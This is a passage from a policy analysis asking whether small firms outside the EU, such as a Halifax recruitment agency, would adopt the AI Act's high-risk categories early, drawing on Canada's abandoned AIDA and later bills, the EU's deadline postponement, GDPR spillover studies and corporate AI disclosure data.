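- take measures against harm and biased output, and test whether they worked;
- give users a way to comment on how the tool performed;
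- publish a plain-language description of how it used the tool and how it dealt with the risks;
- write an accountability framework covering staff roles, training, and policies on risk and data;
- make sure that the vendor's own assessments and tests had taken place, if it had reasonable grounds to think they had not.

The duty to check the vendor would have been a lot of work for 22 people, and the EU mostly leaves that work to providers. AIDA did make some allowance for small firms, since the accountability framework had to reflect the size of the business and the commissioner had to consider size when enforcing the law. But an agency ready for AIDA would still have lacked the individual notices to applicants that Article 26 of the AI Act requires, and probably the six months of logs.

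By a simple count, an agency ready for Article 26 would have covered about three of AIDA's nine main duties for managers. That is well below the share in the previous section's example, where early adoption was worthwhile only if more than about three-fifths of the work could be reused. The count understates the value of preparing for the EU rules, because human oversight probably takes more staff time than a web page or a feedback form. But the government never wrote the regulations that were to set out the details of oversight, testing and publication. A careful owner could therefore have finished sorting the firm's tools in 2024, but could not have finished preparing the controls.

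### Canada after AIDA

While AIDA was still in committee, ISED launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023. Under the code, developers and managers of these systems commit to assessing risks, testing for bias and keeping humans involved. Cohere, OpenText, BlackBerry and Telus were among the first to sign, and IBM and CGI followed within months. Shopify's chief executive publicly refused to sign. The signatories are mostly technology companies, many of them large, and the code does not use the EU's risk categories. It is hardly aimed at a recruiter who buys a CV tool, so the list of signatories doesn't show what small deployers do.

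The signals about a new law were mixed at first, and an owner following the news in 2025 could not have judged how likely one was. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that year, promised in June to stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025). But he also said that C-27 was "not gone", according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. He told The Logic (2025), a business news site, that the government would not bring AIDA back wholesale but was considering which parts to revive, and he warned against a "Wild West" with no regulation.

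On 4 June 2026 the government published its "AI for All" strategy. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, the law professor Geist (2026) wrote that the strategy has many spending programmes but no plans for AI-specific regulation. The government would rely instead on new privacy and online safety laws. On 16 June Solomon told The Logic (2026) that, with those bills before Parliament, the government had the tools it needed.

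The main bill for an ordinary employer is Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, which Solomon tabled on 15 June 2026. The Government of Canada (2026) noted in its announcement that the current private-sector privacy law is more than 25 years old. The bill has no equivalent of AIDA, but it has rules on "automated decision systems". WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the future of Canada's federal private-sector privacy law* says that organisations would have to describe their use of these systems in their privacy policies and give people an explanation of predictions, recommendations or decisions that could affect them in "a legal or similarly significant" way. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* adds that organisations would have to disclose the criteria used and how people can challenge a decision.

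This is the most relevant bill in Ottawa for the Halifax agency. Nova Scotia has no general privacy law for private business, so the federal one applies to the agency. A ranked list of applicants is a recommendation, and whether someone gets an interview could well count as a significant effect. If so, the agency would have to explain its rankings whether or not the tool was "high-risk". Gowling WLG reports maximum fines of $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher maximums for certain offences.

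There is little urgency, though. In late July, Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) listed the bill at second reading, with no debate yet. In October, Geist (2026) listed privacy reform among the subjects of debate in the new sitting. Even if the bill passes, he counts seven steps before it takes full effect, and he expects no substantive change until 2030 or later. The agency could reasonably update its privacy policy the next time it has to edit it, and leave the rest.

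A companion bill, C-34, would impose duties on the companies behind AI chatbots, according to insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). A shop that installs a chatbot on its website is probably not the bill's main target.

Some provinces already have rules in force, and these matter more to a small employer than pending federal bills. Since September 2023, Quebec's privacy reform, Law 25, has required businesses of any size to tell people when they make a decision about them exclusively by automated means. On request, the business must explain the main reasons and let the person put their case to a member of staff. According to Mondaq's *Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry releases proposed amendments to Bill C-27*, Champagne had expected Quebec businesses to follow Law 25 in place of the federal privacy law in C-27, so AIDA's collapse did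 not affect this duty. The duty is narrower than C-36 because it covers only exclusively automated decisions. A recruiter in Montreal who reads the ranked list and sometimes overrules it would probably not be covered.

Since January 2026, Ontario employers with 25 or more staff have had to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. This threshold excludes many small employers. The Halifax agency, with 22 staff, would be exempt even in Toronto, though its larger clients would not. Manitoba's 2026 law on AI covers the public sector, so a private firm would probably notice it only when selling to a public body.

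A Quebec firm that explains an automated rejection is obeying provincial law, and so is an Ontario firm that mentions AI in a job advertisement. A survey should therefore not count either practice as adoption of the AI Act's categories.

A federal AI law is still possible. In August 2026 a privacy lawyer wrote on the blog privacylawyer.ca (2026) that they "fully expect" one, probably under the same new commission that C-36 would put in charge of privacy. The terms of reference of the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology require it to finish a study of AI, including its risks and ethics, by 31 December 2026. *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (Legree, 2026) reports interest from several parties in a permanent House committee on AI. A later government could take up recommendations from such committees, but none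 of this gives a business owner a legal text to prepare for. A Canadian law built around high-risk categories looks much less likely now than in early 2024, and a small firm that started sorting its tools today would be guessing at both the categories and the date.

### The EU moves its own deadline

The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV-ranking tools, were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls these the first formal amendments to the Act since its adoption.

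The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, but the EU published the final text only on 24 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. For eight months, EU firms had to decide whether to prepare for a deadline that would probably be postponed but was still legally in force. Garrigues, in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, expected that many organisations would have to revisit their compliance plans.

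Nobody appears to have measured what the postponement cost firms that had prepared on time, but part of the loss can be estimated. If a small deployer spent 15,000 on preparation sixteen months before it had to, then at 5% a year the early spending cost it only about 950. Running the controls could cost more, since two hours of oversight a week at 50 an hour comes to about 7,000 over the same sixteen months. In that time, the firm might catch bad rankings or win a client who values the oversight. It could also reduce the loss by pausing the controls until 2027.

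Most of the preparation is still usable. The Omnibus did not change the areas in Annex III or the deployer duties in Article 26, so a firm that had classified its tools would not need to do it again. The AI literacy duty became weaker, which may have made some training unnecessary. Providers have more to worry about. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Commission still has to issue guidelines on high-risk requirements, risk management and quality management, so a vendor that finished its documentation early may have to redo some of it.

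Firms with EU business still face the AI Act's high-risk duties, only later, whereas Canada's AI bill collapsed. The National Law Review warns against reading the postponement as a broad pause on AI regulation. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its chatbot notice requirements took effect on schedule in August 2026.

For a firm with no EU business, the delay matters mainly because any EU features in its vendors' software may arrive later. The delay has also rewarded firms that waited, since an owner who ignored the August 2026 deadline saved money and broke no law. Other owners will have noticed, and they have a good reason to question a lawyer's advice to prepare well in advance.

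### Other countries' laws

Australia's record is similar to Canada's. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and published a voluntary standard with much the same content. In its national AI plan of December 2025, the government dropped the mandatory guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws, so small firms that had followed the voluntary standard had procedures that no AI-specific law required.

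In July 2024 the UK government promised a law that would place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but it then repeatedly postponed the bill. The bill was not aimed at small deployers, so a recruitment agency in Leeds, for example, had no reason to prepare for it. The agency's immediate concerns are data protection and equality law, along with the EU Act if it recruits for clients in Ireland.

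Early adopters faced a more concrete risk in Colorado, because the state had passed a law. The 2024 act put duties on deployers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, and gave some relief to deployers with fewer than 50 staff. It was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025, before anyone had to comply, legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026, which gave them another session to rewrite the text.

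Brazil's situation was more like Canada's in 2024. Its Senate passed a bill with EU-style risk levels in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies did not vote on it in 2025. While a bill is pending, a small firm knows roughly what the categories will be but not when they will apply. It would make sense for the firm to list its AI tools, but paying for full controls would be risky.

The AI laws that did pass differ considerably. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. It has a "high-impact" category that includes hiring and loan decisions, but most of its duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer services with it, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A small Korean firm that only buys AI tools should expect changes mainly from its vendors. Japan's 2025 law has no risk categories and no fines. Under it, businesses are asked to cooperate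 with the government's AI policy, which a small firm can do without classifying its systems.

Vietnam went furthest towards the EU model. Its AI law, passed in December 2025 and in force since March 2026, sorts systems by risk and gives duties to deployers as well as providers. A small company in Hanoi that labels its CV tool "high-risk" may be doing so because Vietnamese law requires it to classify its systems. The legislature may have taken the categories from the EU, but a firm that uses them to comply with Vietnamese law is not adopting them voluntarily.

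## What happened outside Europe after the GDPR

The AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring tools are still a year from taking effect, so nobody can yet count the foreign firms that follow them. Researchers have been able to measure the influence abroad of an older EU law, the GDPR. Since 25 May 2018, it has given people in the EU rights over their personal data, such as the right to see, correct or delete it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law covers a business outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. It generally doesn't apply when an American website deals with an American visitor.

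The United States had no general federal privacy law in 2018. An American firm could give its American users the rights in the GDPR, but no general law required it to. A Canadian firm is in roughly the same position with AI today.

### Measuring the effect of a law

The basic method is to record what websites do in the months before a law applies, project that trend forward, and treat a sudden break at the start date as the law's effect. This assumes that nothing else around that time caused the break. Researchers usually check the assumption with a comparison group that the law could not have affected.

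The GDPR left researchers without a good comparison group, because even a website with no European visitors might have copied Google's new privacy policy. Johnson (2022) discusses this problem in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, a review of the field. Suppose that tracking falls by 8% on European websites and by 2% on websites outside the law's reach. If an industry trend caused the 2% fall, the law reduced tracking by about 6% in Europe and had no effect elsewhere. If firms abroad were following the European rules, the law reduced tracking by 8% in Europe and by 2% elsewhere. Researchers can't tell from these figures alone which explanation is right, so they also look at exactly when a change happened and whether it matches something the GDPR specifically requires.

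### What privacy policies promised Americans

Many American websites rewrote their privacy policies in the spring of 2018. In the 2022 law review article *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter followed the policies of 693 popular websites from November 2017 to October 2019. The US group consisted of 357 heavily visited sites run by services based outside the EU. The other 336 were leading German and British sites, which had to comply with the GDPR (Britain was still in the EU). Half of the US group added at least 10% new text between April and July 2018. Only 20 sites had changed that much over the previous winter.

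Much of the new text in privacy policies gave Americans no new rights. Pinterest's policy, for example, listed rights to see, correct and delete data under the words "If you're an EEA user", meaning someone in the European Economic Area. Counting new words would not show who the changes applied to, so human coders read the policies of 150 US and 96 EU sites. They looked for nine items that the GDPR requires: seven rights and two statements about the legal basis for collecting data.

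By October 2018 the EU sites met 6.1 of the nine requirements on average, up from 1.6 in April. The US sites met an average of 3.0 for their European users and only 1.2 for Americans. Of the 150 US sites, 52 promised Europeans more than half of the nine, and 10 promised Americans that much. The GDPR had some effect on Americans, since 44 sites strengthened their protection at least a little, but 10 weakened it.

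Frankenreiter also compared the separate American and European policies of 67 services, which rules out differences between companies as an explanation. Almost half added noticeably more new text to the European policy than to the American one. Amazon rewrote its British and German policies that May but did not change its American one.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, hand-coded privacy policies from firms' American and European websites and found that 75% of the firms used the same policy on both. The sample was 177 firms in a range of markets, according to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers. The 75% figure does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because a firm can publish one text everywhere and still reserve some rights for Europeans, as Pinterest did. The share of firms that gave Americans the full European rights could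 therefore be much lower. Davis told the interviewer that many US policies still did not reflect compliance with the GDPR.

The two studies also differ on why some firms applied one standard to everyone. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis think their results fit the usual explanation, that a firm saves money by running a single standard. Frankenreiter tested that explanation on the 70 US sites that had strengthened their protection for at least some users. If it were right, two kinds of sites should have been more likely to treat everyone alike: those with a large share of European visitors, and smaller sites, which have less to gain from building a system to tell visitors apart. The share of European visitors made no clear difference, and larger sites were more likely than smaller ones to treat everyone alike.

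His preferred explanation is customer demand. In his model, a dating site had an 81% chance of offering everyone the same stronger protection, against 24% for an online shop of the same size. People presumably care more about privacy on a dating site, though the estimate is based on few sites. He also suggests that the largest companies regulated themselves to persuade American regulators that no new law was needed.

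Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that the strongest predictor was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggested that staff in Europe, perhaps in-house lawyers, persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. The finding is consistent with Frankenreiter's result, since a website can have many European visitors without having a European office. The Halifax agency has no office or in-house lawyers in Europe.

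A company also may not do what its policy promises. Facebook announced in 2018 that it would use facial recognition only for people who switched it on. According to a US government complaint that Frankenreiter cites, Europeans had to opt in, but the feature was on by default for many Americans. Companies also narrowed some promises soon after making them. Airbnb's American policy from April 2018 let anyone ask the company to erase their personal information, but by January 2019 full deletion was available only "in certain jurisdictions".

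### Tracking on websites

Software can also measure what a website does, regardless of its stated policy. When a page loads, it often contacts outside companies that supply advertising, visitor statistics or videos, and many of these companies place cookies that let them recognise the visitor later. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues counted these contacts on 110,706 websites, usually twice a month, from May 2017 to November 2018.

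Their model can be written in words as:

*log(D + 1) = the website's usual level + the trend before the GDPR + any change in that trend afterwards + the jump when the GDPR took effect*

D is the number of outside domains that the website contacts. Taking the logarithm turns the jump into a percentage, so an estimated jump of −0.022 means about 2.2% fewer domains. Adding 1 keeps websites with no outside contacts in the sample. Peukert and colleagues estimated the jump separately for four groups, depending on where the website and its audience were.

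| Website | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row, which matters most here, covers 68,567 websites that the GDPR did not bind, about three-fifths of the sample. These sites still cut the number of outside domains they contacted just as the GDPR took effect, but only by 2.2%. They had contacted about 15 each, so the cut was roughly one domain for every three websites. By mid-November 2018, they were contacting well over the number they had contacted just before the GDPR. Their use of cookie-setting domains also returned to its earlier level, then fell again in October, around the time that Safari and Firefox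 began blocking tracking cookies.

Peukert and colleagues are careful about claiming that the GDPR caused the drop, but some of their checks support that explanation. Piracy websites, which ignore the law, showed no significant change. The drop also appeared in a second dataset, collected from the browsers of people in the EU and the US.

The sorting of sites into groups is less certain. A website counted as having an EU audience if it used an EU country's web address, appeared in a traffic ranking for an EU country, or was written in an official EU language other than English. A French-language shop in Quebec would have counted because of its language. Some sites in the bottom row must have had a few European readers, and in 2018 it was unclear how far the GDPR reached. An owner who removed a tracker in case the law applied was reducing a legal risk rather than voluntarily adopting a foreign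 standard.

### Large sites and small ones

Frankenreiter found that bigger websites were more likely to give everyone the same protection, while Peukert and colleagues found that the drop in tracking came mostly from less popular sites. Part of the reason is that the studies define "small" differently. In Frankenreiter's sample, the smallest quarter of sites had up to about 22 million visitors a month. Peukert and colleagues compared the world's 1,000 most visited sites with all the others, and the median site in their sample ranked about 159,000th. Many of Frankenreiter's "small" sites would have been among the most popular in Peukert and colleagues' sample.

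It would also make sense for small sites to remove advertising scripts more readily than they grant a right to deletion. The owner of a small website can remove a script in an afternoon, but a right to deletion means that somebody has to keep answering requests, finding the data and erasing them for years.

For websites outside the GDPR's reach, the difference by popularity is less clear than the headline result suggests. The estimated gap between the top 1,000 sites and the rest was 3.7%, with a standard error of 3.0, so it could easily be due to chance. The 2.2% drop still fairly describes the less popular sites, because they make up nearly all the websites outside the GDPR's reach.

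Neither sample was sorted by number of staff, and a website's popularity doesn't reliably show the size of the firm behind it. A large manufacturer that sells through dealers may have an obscure website, while a firm with ten staff may have a popular one. The tracking data are the closest thing to evidence on small firms, and they show a slight, temporary change in the software on websites.

### European customers, borrowed text and suppliers' tools

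The GDPR gave firms that served Europeans a legal reason to make changes in 2018. In Frankenreiter's sample, US sites known to serve Europeans lengthened their privacy policies by 19% on average, compared with 17% for all US sites. Serving Europeans therefore explains surprisingly little of the added length, though it probably explains more of the new rights, since most of those were for Europeans.

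Peukert and colleagues suggest three reasons why a firm might have followed the GDPR where it did not apply. A firm that already had European users could avoid the cost of running two versions of its service. A firm without European users might have hoped to enter the EU market later and preferred to build its website once. Others might have followed the GDPR because they expected their own country to pass a similar law, which would be anticipatory adoption. The tracking data cannot show how many firms acted for each reason.

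Other firms probably took the wording from somebody else. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, brought its privacy law into line with the GDPR in September 2023. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025) compares tens of thousands of website policies from shortly before and after the change. Eighteen per cent of Swiss websites named a policy generator, an online service that produces privacy policies automatically. Compliance was up to 15 percentage points higher in policies from generators, though firms that use one may already be more careful.

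These Swiss firms were following Swiss law, so they are not voluntary adopters. They are still a useful example of how a business without a lawyer gets its legal text. If a Canadian firm used a generator written for the European market, it could publish a policy with EU-style rights even if no one there had heard of the GDPR. A researcher who collected the policy would probably count it, correctly, as evidence of EU influence, although someone at the company that made the generator chose the wording.

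Suppliers can also change a firm's practice, and the firm may never notice. A website makes fewer outside contacts when its owner removes an advertising script, but also when the advertising company stops passing visitors' data to its own partners. Peukert and colleagues found that technology suppliers that had disclosed collecting personal data received about 6% fewer requests after the GDPR than other suppliers. Either change could explain this difference.

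Websites may also have moved towards suppliers that looked legally safe. Google's share of the market for these tools rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%, while the number of websites contacting its services fell. Peukert and colleagues suggest that a website can reduce its legal risk by choosing a large supplier with the resources to deal with legal challenges. A small employer could, for the same reason, buy hiring software from the biggest vendor and rely on that vendor to comply with the AI Act.

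### How far the comparison with the AI Act holds

Peukert and colleagues thought the comparison was promising. They pointed out that the 2021 draft of the AI Act shared the GDPR's heavy fines and reach beyond the EU, and that both could help it spread. But small deployers would be following the Act under quite different conditions.

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and allowed two years to prepare. Peukert and colleagues found no significant change in tracking when it was adopted. In early April 2018, less than eight weeks before the law took effect, only 4 of the 96 EU websites that Frankenreiter's coders read met most of the nine requirements. By October, 73 did. Although the law was about to bind these firms, nearly all of them left updating their policies until the last weeks.

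If firms prepare for the AI Act as they did for the GDPR, few deployers even in the EU would be ready by late 2026 for duties that start in December 2027. Finding few adopters in Canada at that point would therefore be weak evidence about 2028. Firms may need to start earlier with AI, since training someone to oversee a tool takes longer than editing a web page. Still, the GDPR record gives little reason to expect many firms without a deadline to adopt the categories early.

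The GDPR applies to almost any website that sells to Europeans or tracks them, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what a firm uses AI for. A gift shop in Halifax that ships a few parcels a week to Ireland had to think about the GDPR, but if it uses AI only to write product descriptions, it has no high-risk uses to classify. Fewer small firms will therefore come across the Act's categories, and there may be less demand for cheap templates like those that spread privacy wording.

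A firm could meet some of the GDPR's requirements by changing the text of its privacy policy, yet the average US site gave Americans barely one of the nine items. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that firms were more likely to extend terms to Americans when those terms cost less to honour. Article 26 of the AI Act mostly requires staff time from deployers, so its requirements should spread less easily than changes to a privacy policy.

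However, the GDPR figures may understate how often a small firm with some European work would use one standard. A website can detect where a visitor is and apply the right rules automatically, which helps explain why so many American services could treat Europeans differently, but recruiters have to remember which routine goes with which vacancy. The figures don't indicate what a firm with no European work would do.

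California's privacy law, which took effect in 2020, shares several of the GDPR's rights, and Switzerland's revised privacy law followed in 2023. A firm that had adopted the GDPR's rules early was partly prepared for both. Canadian firms that prepared for AIDA have not benefited in the same way so far, and owners who remember that are less likely to prepare for the next bill.

Researchers could study the GDPR at scale because privacy policies are public and software can count trackers. They can't collect agencies' hiring routines this way. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is the chatbot notice, which already applies and is also public and mostly text. A researcher could open a Canadian shop's chatbot from Halifax and from Dublin and compare what appears. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that companies could show the notice only to Europeans. Privacy studies support this, since Frankenreiter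 cites research showing that many websites already handle cookies differently for visitors in the EU. If the notice did appear in Halifax, the researcher would still have to ask the shop whether it or its vendor had turned the notice on.

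## What large companies say about the AI Act in their disclosures

Researchers can search listed companies' annual reports, sustainability reports and AI policies for mentions of the AI Act. The largest search so far is the AI Company Data Initiative, a joint project of UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Their *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) reports the initiative's first results, which cover 2,972 companies.

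Nearly half of the companies that name the Act as a framework they follow are based outside the EU. This is weaker evidence of voluntary adoption than it seems, because these companies make up only about 3% of the sample and the Act probably binds many of them, although Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) described them as having no legal obligation to follow it.

### The sample and the method

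The Initiative set out to study large companies. It set each industry's share of the sample based on the risks that AI poses to its workforce, then ranked the companies in each industry by market value and number of employees, giving priority to the largest. It aimed to draw roughly 60% of companies from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones. Investors could also nominate companies, which replaced lower-ranked ones.

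A language model read each company's public documents and filled in a questionnaire. Its instructions were to record only answers that a document gave explicitly, and to put anything that needed interpretation in a separate notes field. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample by hand, and companies could correct or add to their own entries.

This cautious method should produce few false reports of adoption. The checks provide limited evidence for the question here, though, because a random tenth of the sample would include only about ten of the companies outside the EU that cite the Act.

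### From "nearly half" to 3%

| Group | Share | Approximate number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | – | 2,972 |
| Say they follow at least one formal AI governance framework | 13% of the sample | 386 |
| Name the AI Act as such a framework | 53% of those | 205 |
| Name the AI Act and are based outside the EU | 47% of those | 96 |

Because of rounding, the figure of 96 companies could be anywhere from about 91 to 102. The 13% is also uncertain. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO give 28.7% in one place, but this seems to be a misprint, since the same passage puts most industries below 15%. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report*, a short summary, gives 10%, which would reduce the 96 companies to about 74. With either 13% or 10%, companies outside the EU that cite the Act are between 2% and 4% of the sample.

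Companies outside the EU are less likely to cite the Act than "nearly half" suggests, because they make up most of the sample. Only 676 of the companies are in Europe apart from the UK, so at least 77% of the sample is based outside the EU, compared with 47% of the companies that cite the Act. At least 16% of the EU companies cite it, against at most about 4% of the others.

Euronews gives a "citation rate" of 28% for Asia, which must be Asia's share of the citing companies outside the EU, or about 27 companies. That would be 2% of the 1,279 Asian companies in the sample. If 28% of the Asian companies cited the Act, there would be about 358 of them, but only 205 companies cite it anywhere. The United States is the largest source of citing companies outside the EU, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times. The regional breakdown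 has no separate figure for Canada and groups it with other North American companies, 600 in total.

The share of companies that cite any framework, whether the AI Act or another, varies widely by industry. It is 34.4% in communication services, 26.6% in information technology and 24.1% in finance, but only 9.7% among industrial companies and 2.9% in energy. The Foundation and UNESCO suggest that the leading industries adopted AI earlier and so needed formal controls sooner. This classification counts recruitment agencies as industrial companies, along with airlines and machine makers. So even among very large companies in the Halifax agency's broad sector, about nine in ten cite no framework.

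The comparison with other frameworks is better evidence of EU influence. Of the companies that cite a framework, 12% (about 46) name the NIST AI RMF, a voluntary American framework, and 10% (about 39) name an international ISO/IEC standard. Even if every company that cites the NIST framework were outside the EU, about twice as many companies there would still cite the AI Act. Companies outside the EU that want to publicly cite a framework for their AI policy seem more likely to choose the EU's law than one designed for voluntary use.

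Many companies choose neither. Among those citing a framework, 43.6% name one the Initiative classed as "other", often an internal scheme. About three-quarters cite only one framework, so there is little sign here that companies borrow from several regulators at once, which Crum's theory would lead us to expect.

### Whether the Act already binds these companies

A company headquartered outside the EU can still have duties under the Act. A Toronto bank that uses AI in a Frankfurt branch is a deployer located in the EU, and a Texan software maker that sells a hiring tool in Spain is a provider on the EU market. Slaughter and May (2026) considers the provider test "reasonably well-established" in EU law. Many companies large enough to enter the sample will have customers, staff or a subsidiary in Europe. Euronews is inconsistent about whether these companies have a legal duty, and it misstates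 when the high-risk duties begin.

The Brussels Times attributes the finding to access to the EU market, the Act's reach beyond the EU, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. These are good reasons for a multinational to take the Act seriously, but they apply only to companies with some European business.

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that the de facto effect would be particularly likely in large American technology companies with high-risk systems. American companies' lead among those citing the Act is consistent with that prediction, but it is equally consistent with American companies preparing to obey the law in Europe and changing nothing at home.

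To test the forecast properly, we would need to know whether each of the 96 companies does business in the EU and whether its policy also protects people elsewhere. Even a worldwide policy can reserve its new rights for Europeans, as Pinterest's did.

Until someone collects those facts, 96 is best read as an upper limit on the number of companies in the sample that publicly follow the Act without being bound by it. The Foundation cautioned in remarks reported by Euronews that the effect is not yet broad-based.

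The number may also be higher because the results are from 2025, when companies still expected the high-risk duties to begin in August 2026. If a later round shows that companies outside the EU kept citing the Act after the postponement, that would suggest they had reasons other than the deadline.

### What a citation leaves open

Citing the Act is the shallowest form of adoption. To sort its systems by risk, a company first needs a list of them, and only 2.7% of the sample, about 80 companies, publicly report a formal registry of their AI models. Even if all 80 also cite the Act, at least 125 of the 205 citing companies, or about 60%, do not publicly report one. A model registry differs somewhat from a list of software sorted by Annex III, however, and a company that only buys AI may keep its list under another name.

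The figures on controls cover the whole sample, so they do not show whether companies that cite the Act do better than the others.

| Public evidence of | Share of all companies |
|---|---|
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| An assessment of effects on human rights | 7% |
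| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

Companies report board oversight, which is easy to announce, more than three times as often as a policy on human oversight. Companies that report one control also tend to report others. Of the 836 that report an impact assessment, 28.7% also report a human-oversight policy, while the other figures imply a rate of about 6% among the rest. But this could be because companies with bigger compliance departments adopt more controls of every kind, whatever framework they cite.

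The Initiative found 447 companies that publicly say they use AI in human resources, mostly in recruitment and general personnel software. That is more than twice the number that cite the AI Act, so at least 242 of them don't cite it. Some of their tools may only schedule interviews, which would be exempt. Others probably rank applicants, as the Halifax agency's does. Only 7.4% of the 447 say they consult diversity and inclusion staff about AI projects.

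An earlier round covered 1,000 companies. Katie Fowler, the Foundation's director of responsible business, reported in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* that 76% of those with an AI strategy had management oversight of it, but only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them. A recruiter who has never seen the company's policy is unlikely to apply its categories, so daily work at some of these companies may not follow their written policies.

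A company's silence doesn't prove that it does nothing. The Initiative recorded missing or ambiguous answers as "insufficient information", so some of the 72% with no reported impact assessment may carry them out privately. Fowler herself drops this distinction in *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, where she writes that the 72% "conduct no AI impact assessments".

Companies have sensible reasons not to discuss the AI Act in their disclosures. Most of a deployer's duties under Article 26, such as keeping logs and training an overseer, produce internal records that nobody has to publish. Lawyers may also advise against publicly naming a standard that a customer could later accuse the company of failing to meet. Counting companies by their disclosures therefore probably misses some that keep careful records, while fully counting those that have written only one sentence about the Act.

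### Annual reports, pledges and the code for model makers

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports filed by over 7,000 companies with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in the 2024 filings. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Many passages were generic or gave few details about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

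These filings are also limited evidence of adoption, because companies must use them to tell investors what could seriously harm their business. A company that mentions the AI Act there may be warning of fines or lost European sales, which suggests that it expects the Act to bind it. It has not promised to follow the Act anywhere else.

Larger companies seem to disclose more. Fowler cites a finding that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The broader study's figure of 43% comes from a different year and method, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of size. In the Foundation's earlier round, 38% of companies in the Americas had published an AI policy. Companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa were generally ahead, and Fowler thinks this was probably because the AI Act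 was approaching.

Companies also write about AI because investors want them to. *Decoding AI Disclosure 2025* (2025), by FTI Consulting, Trinity College Dublin and Mason Hayes & Curran, examined the reports of Europe's 50 largest companies. It named the AI Act as the main cause of changes in AI governance and reporting, alongside growing demand from institutional investors. More of these companies now mention AI policies and board oversight, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU firms disclosing more detail on use of artificial intelligence*. Investor demand could influence a listed company in Toronto just as much, but not a recruitment agency owned by its founder.

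Companies that sign the AI Pact, an EU scheme, go beyond citing the Act and pledge to prepare for it before its duties apply. More than 230 have signed, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal. The pledged actions include mapping their AI systems and ensuring human oversight, so a company that kept such a pledge would have sorted its systems and applied some of the controls. But most of the pledges come from companies that expect the Act to bind them, and signing doesn't show that a company has finished the mapping.

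OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, and Meta refused. Their decisions don't show how small deployers will act, because the code is a way for makers of large models to show that they meet duties the Act already places on them. A firm that only buys a CV tool doesn't have those duties and has nothing to sign. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a law firm's note, calls the code "a voluntary compliance mechanism", which means that model makers can choose whether to use it but must still meet the underlying duties.

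The AI Act requires model makers to publish a summary of the data they trained on. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 39 of these summaries and counted another 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). It found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. If large developers omit documents the law requires, researchers can hardly expect full public records from companies that follow the Act by choice.

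### Why "small-cap" companies are not small firms

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO compare companies by size, but their smallest group is "small-cap" companies, those worth less than $2 billion on the stock market. Such a company can easily have thousands of staff. Half of the small-cap companies are in Asia, while 45% of the largest companies, those worth $50 billion or more, are in North America, so region may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

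| Public evidence of | Worth $50 billion or more | Worth under $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 60% | 33% |
| A dedicated AI oversight body | 50.8% | 30% |
| Staff or other resources for AI governance | 46.5% | 22% |
| Independent AI ethics resources | 16.4% | 6% |

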